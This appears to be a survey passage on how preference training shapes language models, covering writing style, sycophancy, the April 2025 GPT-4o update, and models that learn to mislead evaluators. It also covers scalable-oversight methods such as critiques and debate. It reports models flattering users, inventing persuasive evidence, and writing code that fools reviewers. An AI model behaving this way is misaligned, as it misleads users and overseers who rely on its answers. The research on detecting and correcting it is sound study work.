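*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their finished versions by having both continue the same openings of human-written texts, including fiction, news, essays and scientific abstracts. The continuations were of similar length. The detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the finished models' continuations as AI-written, but only 9.2% of the base models'. For another detector, GPTZero, the figures were 84.5% and 2.9%. The finished models' text also shared fewer and shorter word sequences with a large collection of text from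 before 2023. Most of what detectors recognise therefore comes from training after pretraining, not from machine writing as such.

Much of this style seems separable from the rest of what a model does. Anand's team measured the average difference between the internal activity of a base model and that of its finished version, then removed that component from the finished model's activity as it wrote. For 8 of 11 models, Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 percentage points. The team reports that the text stayed relevant and coherent. But finished models have been through supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so this comparison doesn't show which one produced the style.

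*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) separates the training stages by using two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a copy after each stage. Each copy wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers then ran the stories through the base model of the other family and recorded its average surprise per token, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

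| Stage that wrote the stories | Surprise, OLMo-2 | Surprise, Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.915 | 2.105 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 9.2% lower than base | 24.9% lower than base |
| After DPO | 7.0% lower than base | 24.0% lower than base |

After fine-tuning, Zephyr's choice of tokens narrowed from the equivalent of about eight equally likely options to about five. Almost all of the drop came from supervised fine-tuning, and DPO slightly reversed it. Karouzos and colleagues (2026), whom Nik Khah and Bahreini cite, also found that supervised fine-tuning was a major source of lost variety.

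DPO did change another measure, each story's surprise under the family's fully trained model minus its surprise under the family's base model. For OLMo-2, this difference went from −0.12 for the fine-tuned model's stories to −0.57 for the DPO model's. So DPO moved the writing further towards the family's own style without making it more predictable to an outside model. The study covers two families of 7-billion-parameter models and only very short fiction. It measures how predictable each story is, not how much the stories differ from one another.

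The causes of the loss of variety are less certain than the measurements. The DPO survey attributes the loss to the form of the KL penalty, which averages over the answers the policy writes, so answers it has stopped writing have little effect on the penalty. A policy that drops half of the reference model's output and doubles the probability of the rest has a divergence of only log 2, or 0.69. If the average were taken over the reference model's answers instead, the divergence would be infinite. This explains why the penalty allows a loss of variety but not why one happens, since the best policy under the penalty keeps the reference model's ratio of probabilities between any two answers that score the same.

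Another proposal is that the scores themselves favour ordinary text. According to Nik Khah and Bahreini, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trace part of the narrowing to annotators' preference for familiar writing, which they call typicality bias. Even a slight bias could matter. Suppose a model writes one of two equally good openings 60% of the time and the other 40%, and annotators choose the common one in 52% of comparisons. The reward model then scores it about 0.08 higher. With a penalty weight β of 0.05, the best policy writes the common opening 88% of the time. These numbers are invented to illustrate that the mechanism could work, and they are not evidence that it accounts for the style of any real model.

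Typicality bias in the comparisons also can't directly explain a change that appears before DPO begins. It could act indirectly, because developers now often use other models to write the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. If those models had already been through preference training, the new model would learn their style. Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment with novels fits this explanation, since fine-tuning GPT-4o on the work of published authors removed most of what Pangram detected.

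## What happens when people prefer the worse answer?

A reward model can do harm even when it correctly predicts what people would prefer. If people prefer the worse of two answers, an accurate reward model gives that answer the higher score, and training makes answers like it more common. More comparisons or a larger reward model would not help, because they only bring the learned score closer to people's choices. This problem is different from over-optimisation, which happens when the reward model is wrong about what people would prefer.

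To measure this problem, researchers need to know which answer is better without relying on ordinary judges. They can use questions with known answers, or check a sample of the answers much more carefully than the judges did. Some also change one feature of an answer, such as its tone, and see whether the judgements change.

### Confidence and length

A confident tone hides factual errors, as Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023). They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. In some cases, an instruction that the judges couldn't see told the model to sound cautious and uncertain, or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer, and their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. Leaving out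 answers in which the model refused the request, the two groups found factual errors in these shares of the answers:

| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones in the opposite order to the researchers. In assertive answers, they reported about one error for every eleven the researchers found. The researchers checked 300 answers across five writing styles, so their percentages are rough. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. That explains why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why the crowdworkers found more.

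A separate group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality. These scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. The correlation doesn't show whether judges reward confidence or good answers sound more confident. The judges saw two answers at a time but scored them instead of choosing a winner. If confidence biases choices, judges will notice fewer errors in a confident answer and be more likely to pick it when they notice none.

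In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and answers that misrepresented something in the request had a much smaller effect. The team also included some answers that the same model had written to a different request. Judges rightly called these irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, faults that don't depend on the request. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression early and let it influence their more specific judgements. If so, asking annotators to judge accuracy separately from style would only partly solve the problem.

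Length also affects judgements. In the same study, quality scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive. Hosking's team also cites a comparison of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human ones. People preferred ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time, although 52% of its answers contained errors. The researchers attribute this preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models, offers rankings that correct for such effects. Its "style control" adds terms for length and formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, to the Bradley-Terry model. Like the length correction Stiennon's team used, this may also remove some real quality, since a list can make instructions easier to follow.

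### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or please them when the facts or good judgement call for something else. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it and less if the user claimed to dislike it. When a user questioned an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and Llama 2's fell the most.

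All five assistants had learned from human feedback, but they had also been through pretraining and other stages that could have produced the habit. The researchers therefore looked at the comparisons themselves. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Bai and colleagues' dataset and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful, how assertive and how well matched to the user's beliefs they were. They then fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the features replace the scores:

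P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and each α measures how much people care about that feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs that were not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthful answers also had an advantage. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

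Training can magnify a small preference for agreeable answers, just as it can magnify a slight preference for familiar text. If agreeable answers won 56% of comparisons, the best policy for a penalty weight β of 0.1 would raise a model's rate of agreement from 20% to 74%.

This calculation assumes that the two answers are otherwise equal, but when the user is wrong, the answer that agrees loses whatever credit people would have given it for being truthful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that light training increases agreement with false claims if the agreeing answers have a higher average score than the correcting ones. Under heavier training, the averages matter less, because the best policy weights each answer by exp(r/β), which grows fastest for the highest scores.

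The direction of the change can therefore reverse as training continues. Suppose a model corrects a mistaken user half the time and agrees half the time. Every correction scores 1. Nine out of ten agreeing answers score 0, but the tenth is so charming that it scores 3. Agreeing answers then average only 0.3, and the best policy behaves as follows:

| Penalty weight β | How often the model agrees |
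|---|---|
| Before training | 50% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 85% |

Light training makes the model more honest, but heavy training makes it much less honest. The scores in the example could match people's preferences exactly. Shapira and colleagues also show that the change is small if the original model almost never agrees with the false claim, because there is little agreement to amplify. In their computer experiments, reward models often scored agreement higher than correction, and this changed the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried.

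Sharma's team found a less uniform pattern with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. As they optimised answers against it more strongly, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. When they gave the reward model a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers, best-of-n picked more truthful answers than it did without that request. The reward model could evidently distinguish truthful answers from untruthful ones better than its ordinary scores suggested, but training on people's choices had not made truth the priority.

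### How much do the comparisons favour agreement?

Many users are right, so an analysis that counts all agreement as sycophancy will overestimate how common sycophancy is. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), at Meta, tried to separate sycophancy from justified agreement. They used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. In a check on 299 examples, the grader matched the majority verdict of three researchers 92% of the time. The team applied the grader to three collections of human choices: Bai and colleagues' dataset, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries to study differences in values.

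| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was harmless. For example, when users made valid factual claims, people favoured the more agreeable answer by about 14 points in both Bai's data and Chatbot Arena, as good judges should.

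The datasets differed most on claims that deserved correction. When users held an invalid view on a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Bai's crowdworkers favoured it by only 3.4 points, and Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Arena's voters judge answers to their own requests, while Bai's crowdworkers were asked to choose as if they had written the request. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the measured preference depends partly on who is asked and how.

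These results weaken the claim that people generally want flattery, but the comparisons may still contribute to sycophancy. A reward model trained on many cases where agreement was right may learn to reward agreement even where it is wrong. Sycophancy also has causes outside preference training. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

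### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time. By Sunday the 27th, the company could see that something was wrong. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

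OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement published soon afterwards, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May the company gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

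Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't report how much each change contributed, so the episode is not a controlled test of how ratings affect a model.

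The tests before release failed to catch the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, but the trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against the users' approval and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

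A thumbs-up is different from a pairwise choice, so this episode does not prove that training on human comparisons produces flattery, though people sometimes cite it as proof. If a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan and receives warm praise, they may well give it a thumbs-up without having seen the candid answer that would have pointed out the missing costs. A person comparing the two answers would at least see the criticism and could recognise its value. Users also rate answers to their own requests, whereas annotators usually judge answers to other people's requests and follow written instructions.

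The Chatbot Arena figures show that comparing answers side by side doesn't remove the bias. Some users would still choose the praise over the criticism after reading both. OpenAI's user trials normally include side-by-side preferences along with ratings and usage, but the company did not report those results separately for this update. The episode is therefore good evidence that optimising for users' approval can make a widely used model worse, but weaker evidence about how trained annotators choose between two answers.

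### Does training teach models to mislead their judges?

Flattery is usually easy to recognise once someone points it out. Training could also make wrong answers look right, which would be more serious. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using human evaluators and tasks with known correct answers.

In the reading task, a model received a question about a long passage, chose between two possible answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every one of the tests supplied with the problem, of which there were 34 on average. The team fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters on examples of each task, then trained them further with PPO. They used three different rewards:

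- For reading, one reward model imitated people's verdicts on single arguments, which those people had judged without a time limit.
- Another reading model learned from about 39,000 pairwise choices made on Chatbot Arena.
- For programming, no reward model was involved. A program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

The programming reward was meant to imitate human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Its correlation with people's judgments was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's judgments.

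The researchers then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students experienced in Python. Evaluators judged one answer at a time, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after this training. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, which they could run on their own tests, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The team measured false approvals, where an evaluator accepted a wrong answer, only on questions that both versions of the model had got wrong.

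| Task and reward | Rise in approval | False approvals, before and after | All mistaken verdicts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on single arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Evaluators approved more answers in all three cases, although the share of correct answers barely rose. In the first case, their judgments became less accurate than random guessing. They kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after the model was trained, and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

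Evaluators' comments and the answers suggest how this happened. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained one invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and was less likely to switch from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote programs that were hard to follow, so evaluators relied more on running tests. One of its programs passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote, and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passed only 27% of the full set.

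Wen and colleagues also trained models using true correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or even fell, and false approvals increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. This supports their view that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The study is closer to a test of hurried approval than of careful comparison. Only one of the three cases involved learning from pairwise choices, and none of the evaluators made such a choice themselves. A judge who also saw an argument for the other answer might have noticed that the quotations conflicted. The evaluators' mistakes on more than 40% of answers before the extra training also show that three minutes is very little time for a 5,000-token passage.

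### The attempt to repeat the result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had intended to build on this experiment. When they ran the original code, the reward again went up during training and accuracy went slightly down. But the trained model gave the same letter as its answer to nearly every question. Looking for the cause, they found several problems that the original paper had not mentioned.

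The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before showing it to the model being trained. Chandna and co-workers had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and in about 86–88% of cases it judged that the passage did not contain enough information to settle the question. The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but never the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

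Under these conditions, a reading model can learn to be persuasive but rarely to be right. Chandna and colleagues therefore argue that the experiment does not represent ordinary training, in which a developer would try to give both models enough information.

They repeated one of the three cases, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both the model and the reward model the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy now rose with the reward, from 49% to 72% according to the main text, or from 36% to 70% according to the appendix. With the full passage available, answering correctly was apparently an effective way to earn the reward.

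This doesn't show exactly what went wrong in the original. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but hid the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, as they had expected, but it did not fall as the reward rose, as it had originally. So the change of model or the added reasoning must explain part of the difference. In their summary, they attribute the original pattern "entirely" to the missing information, which is a stronger claim than this test supports. They had too little computing time to separate the causes.

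They also did not repeat the part with human evaluators. A model that is right 72% of the time still makes errors, and nobody has measured whether people find those errors more convincing than before.

The original team replied that they had left the information out deliberately. They argued that people with limited time can't check every claim against a long article, and that a reward model without the passage imitates that situation. They added that cutting long inputs is common in widely used training software, and that smaller companies may have to do it even if the leading laboratories don't. They still described the effect as unintended, but accepted that what counts as unintended is debatable.

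The reply reasonably defends the experiment as interesting, but it changes what the experiment is about. Evaluators in the study had the passage but little time to read it, whereas the reward model did not have the passage at all. Readers of the original paper would also have assumed that the model being trained had access to the text it was answering questions about.

The study still shows that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate when its reward doesn't depend on the facts. Real people accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers, and the re-examination gives no reason to doubt those measurements. The programming result is less affected, since most of the problem descriptions were complete, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if the cut-off descriptions explained most of it. But the reward in that experiment was a pair of tests, so the result is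 weak evidence about learning from comparisons. The study no longer supports the claim that standard training on people's choices makes models more convincing without making them more accurate by default. In the one case that used such choices, better information made the model more accurate.

Chandna and co-workers agree that, in theory, optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead. They accept that this has happened in products trained on users' ratings, and they think the risk is plausible for future models. But they argue that the experiment probably exaggerates the effect in training that relies on annotators.

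### When the model is abler than its judges

Collecting more judgements can make shared mistakes worse, because a larger panel more reliably picks the answer most people prefer, even when that answer is flawed. In the earlier example of a confident but flawed answer, judges picked the sound one only 44% of the time. A majority of five such judges would pick the sound answer 39% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 11% of the time.

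Checking how often annotators agree doesn't reveal whether they preferred the worse answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that annotators work under similar conditions, which can push their judgements in the same direction. Selecting annotators for high agreement could even remove the few who noticed the error.

Judges' shared mistakes matter more as a model improves, even if nothing in its training favours persuasion. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers contain an obvious error, which judges notice 80% of the time, and another 10% contain a subtle error, which they notice 5% of the time. Judges notice 55% of the flawed answers. If training reduces the obvious errors from 20% to 2% and leaves the subtle ones alone, the model makes fewer than half as many errors as before. But judges now notice only about 18% of the flawed answers, because most of the remaining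 errors are subtle. Their approval is therefore weaker evidence that a particular answer is correct, although approving a larger share of flawed answers doesn't prove that the model has learned to mislead them.

Training can also increase the number of subtle errors, because it favours whichever version of a false argument convinces more judges. This can happen even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone or internally represent the argument as false, as long as it occasionally produces both the more and the less convincing version. If a model argues better than its judges do, it can also produce more kinds of errors that they would accept. Collecting new comparisons helps when a reward model is out of date, but it would not fix this problem, because the judges would still prefer the more convincing false argument.

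A true answer can also be convincing, and the evidence usually supports it. In Sharma's study, people and reward models tended to prefer truthful answers to well-written ones that confirmed a user's mistake, but not reliably. According to Wen's team, the misleading answers in the human part of that study came from a model instructed to deceive, so ordinary answers might fool fewer people. The outcome depends on whether the judge can use the evidence. Someone who can look up a date or test a program thoroughly will often favour the truth, while someone choosing between two long proofs in an unfamiliar field may have only the writing to go on.

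The same limit applies to claims that a model has surpassed the people who trained it. A win rate over human experts measures the judges' preferences, so if the judges share the annotators' biases, training can raise the win rate without improving the model's work. Developers often read a few examples themselves as a safeguard, but Wen and colleagues point out that misleading answers can fool developers in the same way.

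## Can judges be helped to compare answers beyond their own skill?

Judges who would otherwise have to rely on the writing alone might choose better with help. Their choices would still be the training signal, but they would first see a list of suspected faults, read an argument between two models, or get a smaller piece of work to judge. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of supervising systems that may be better at the task than their supervisors.

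### Corrected or persuaded?

An experiment at OpenAI shows why such help is hard to test. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find faults in a model's summaries of some aspect of a passage. Annotators working alone found faults in 54% of the summaries and gave them an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. Annotators who could also see eight short criticisms of each summary, written by the same model, found faults in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. These results alone don't show whether the criticisms revealed real faults or persuaded people to see faults that weren't there.

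Testing whether help lets judges compare answers beyond their own skill requires someone who knows more than they do. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a test, now known as sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than the non-experts who judge it but less capable than experts. The non-experts get help, and the researchers then score their answers against the experts'. If the help brings the non-experts' answers closer to the experts', it has corrected the judges and not merely persuaded them. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) tried a simplified version on two sets of hard questions. People questioned an imperfect model in conversation, which worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well".

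The judges' approval can't replace the experts' answers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their reading model for correctness alone, approval hardly rose, because the model's explanations stayed unconvincing and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. But checking against experts' answers works only where somebody knows the answer, and the methods being tested are meant for tasks that nobody can check.

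To have known flaws to test against, Saunders and colleagues asked some annotators to write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw and record what it was. Other annotators found that flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The writers also judged whether each reported flaw was real, and accepted 71% of those found with critiques and 73% of those found without. The critiques therefore helped people find more flaws without making them noticeably less careful.

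### Written critiques

An improvement of that size could reverse the effect of training. In the earlier example, judges who miss the flaw pick the flawed but attractive answer 80% of the time. If judges notice the flaw 27% of the time, they choose the sound answer in 42% of comparisons. If they notice it 45% of the time, they choose the sound answer in 56%, so training would make the flaw rarer instead of more common. These detection rates come from a different task, and the calculation assumes that the critic never invents a fault.

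Direct tests of whether help improves comparisons have been less encouraging. Saunders's team first tried to help annotators choose between two answers, measuring accuracy against the verdicts of five unaided people. Critiques written by people made a single judge significantly more accurate, but the gain from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from noise, and the team moved on to studying fault-finding.

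A critic can help only if it can put the problem into words. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared three abilities on one scale:

- **Generation:** the average quality of one answer from the model.
- **Discrimination:** the quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by the model's own estimate of whether each contains flaws.
- **Critique:** the quality of the better of two answers when the model criticises both and a person decides which criticism is more serious.

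On summaries, discrimination gave better results than critique, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. This suggests that the models could recognise some bad answers without being able to explain why they were bad. The discriminator may also have used clues that make poor explanations, such as the style of a careless writer. On artificial tasks, the better method varied. Critique did better on addition and reading questions, perhaps because an exact check of each criticism gave it extra information.

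OpenAI later trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find bugs in code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors added subtle bugs to programs ChatGPT had written and described each one, so the researchers knew what a reviewer should find. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors reviewing the code without AI help. The contractors typically had five years' experience of the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but they wrote short reviews and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

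The team also trained discriminators to tell whether a contractor had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the best discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. In this experiment, a model could sometimes point out a fault that a discriminator had missed, which is the opposite of the gap in the summary experiment.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reread the answer alongside the critique, which led to a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second annotator lowered the rating of "flawless" answers by that much only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. There was also no independent check on the new ratings, so the critiques may have misled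 some reviewers.

McAleese's team ran one experiment on pairs in which one answer was known to be correct. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two solutions to a hard programming problem passed its tests. Critiques of both solutions did not help them significantly. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to find a correct solution but generated only one critique of each program, and they suspect that this mismatch was the cause. They also used an early version of the critic.

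*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) extends the idea to critiques of critiques. It proposes that judging a critique is easier than judging the answer, and that judging a critique of that critique is easier still. The paper reports experiments with people and with models that support this.

### Debate between two models

In a debate, the judge still chooses between two answers, but a model argues for each. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Two copies of a model that had read the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation as genuine or unverified. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, which argued for the correct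 answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

| Help for the judge | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The full story | At least 89% | 93% |

The accuracy figure for people with the full story comes from an earlier study. Debate brought people almost to that level, the clearest success for any method of helping people choose between two answers. If accuracy were the same on every question, a label from an unaided judge would carry about 0.03 bits of information, and a label from a judge who saw a debate would carry about 0.47 bits, roughly 16 times as much.

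Khan's team then made the models more persuasive by sampling several arguments and keeping the one that a preference model rated most likely to impress a judge. Model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as a single adviser became more persuasive, possibly because a debater defending a false answer faces an opponent who can quote the passage that refutes it. Training would also push models to be persuasive, so this result matters more for training than the accuracy figures alone.

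But the judges in this study lacked information rather than skill. Anyone who read the right passage could usually answer the question, which isn't true of a long proof. Khan and colleagues also warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, on which the judges already held strong views, rather than on hidden stories. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs but by only 4.7% for sceptical judges, who most needed correcting.

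Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used only models as judges, but let them see the whole problem. One model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, cutting approvals of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so a single critique may do as well as a full debate. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

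*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a study, planned for 400 people, of whether jargon, wordiness, fallacies and anchoring (giving too much weight to the first thing heard) sway the verdicts of human judges in such debates.

### Splitting a long task into parts

Researchers can also help judges by asking them a smaller question. Wu and colleagues had their model summarise novels in stages. At each stage, annotators compared two summaries of only the text the model had been given, which was short enough to read. The researchers estimated that collecting data on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

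To test the result, the researchers paid two people to read each of 40 new books, write a summary and rate the other summaries. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and more than 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than the human summaries. Errors accumulated from stage to stage. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand for a dance, and the model reported a marriage proposal. A judge who saw only that passage could easily miss the mistake. Splitting a book into parts also loses anything that develops gradually, such as resentment that builds through details too minor for a chapter summary.

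The same project tested comparisons fairly against demonstrations, which Stiennon's team had found too expensive to do. On summaries of single passages, training on 5,000 demonstrations plus 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training on 10,000 demonstrations. A model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. The same pool of annotators supplied both kinds of data, and the comparisons took them less time.

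*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies splitting to requests that users can't fully specify. The system turns a complex task into a tree of small decisions, and a non-expert picks or ranks options at each one. It carries these preferences forward, so the user never has to understand the whole task. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that splitting will work for open-ended research. The parts would still need judgement, and existing methods can't properly combine uncertain verdicts that depend on one another. If ten checks of a report all rely on the same doubtful assumption, ten approvals provide little more evidence than one.

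### Paying for expertise

Developers can also hire judges who know more, but this is expensive. For *MM-RLHF* (2025), a preference dataset for answers that involve images, more than 50 annotators worked for two months, and eight research experts checked the results. The team considers the cost an obstacle to enlarging such datasets and hopes to have a reward model do some of the work.

Cheaper judges may often disagree with the people they replace, though the evidence is indirect. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had crowdworkers relabel texts that human coders had already labelled for 14 research papers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the crowdworkers' agreement with the coders averaged 0.20, while language models averaged 0.33. The task was labelling texts, though, not choosing between answers.

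Combining people with tools may achieve more than either can alone. The team behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to collect preference data for reward models, relabelled examples that it had already verified by hand, and reports two agreement rates for each method:

| Who chose | Agreement with the verified labels |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 75% and 63% |
| People without model help | 81% and 76% |
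| People and model together | 87% and 77% |
| People and model, with similar past examples | 93% and 84% |

The team used its own judgement as the standard, so these figures measure how closely each method matched that judgement and may overstate the gain in accuracy.

Judging some answers takes more expertise than any one person has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) describes a method in which specialists only rule out options within their own fields. A heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. A model can be trained on many such partial judgments even when nobody can confirm the right answer.

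### Does help bring in the helper's mistakes?

A model that helps judge answers, called a critic, may introduce its own errors into the judgements. The risk is greatest when the same model or a closely related one wrote the answer, because the critic may miss the same errors the writer did. In the example of the attractive but flawed answer, help raised the share of correct choices from 42% to 56%. If the critic also invented faults in the sound answer, and these made judges reject it in 11% of comparisons, the share would fall to about half.

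CriticGPT reported imaginary bugs and trivial complaints much more often than human reviewers did, though less often than ChatGPT. Contractors who started from its critique and could delete or change any comment made these errors less often than CriticGPT alone, but more often than people working alone. McAleese and colleagues could make CriticGPT more cautious, but it then missed more real bugs, and they don't know which balance between invented and missed bugs would produce the best training data.

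The way help is presented affects how much people rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts more accurately with an AI assistant. But they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only the search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging a model that is usually right. In one, GPT-4 guided some participants through checking its own claims. The paper concludes that useful help is hard to provide in this situation.

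Models can also trust too readily when they act as judges. In the two pairings where a critic did not help, Elasky and colleagues found that the judge checked the answer far less often after the critic gave its opinion, and treated that opinion as testimony. This evidence favours giving judges help they can verify, such as a quotation or an input that makes a program fail, over a bare verdict.

### Have helped choices trained better models?

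Of these methods, splitting has the most complete test, because Wu's team trained a model on the easier comparisons and then had people who had read the books rate its summaries. Developers also train reward models on choices made by experts and by people using tools, as the *MM-RLHF* and *Skywork-Reward-V2* teams did.

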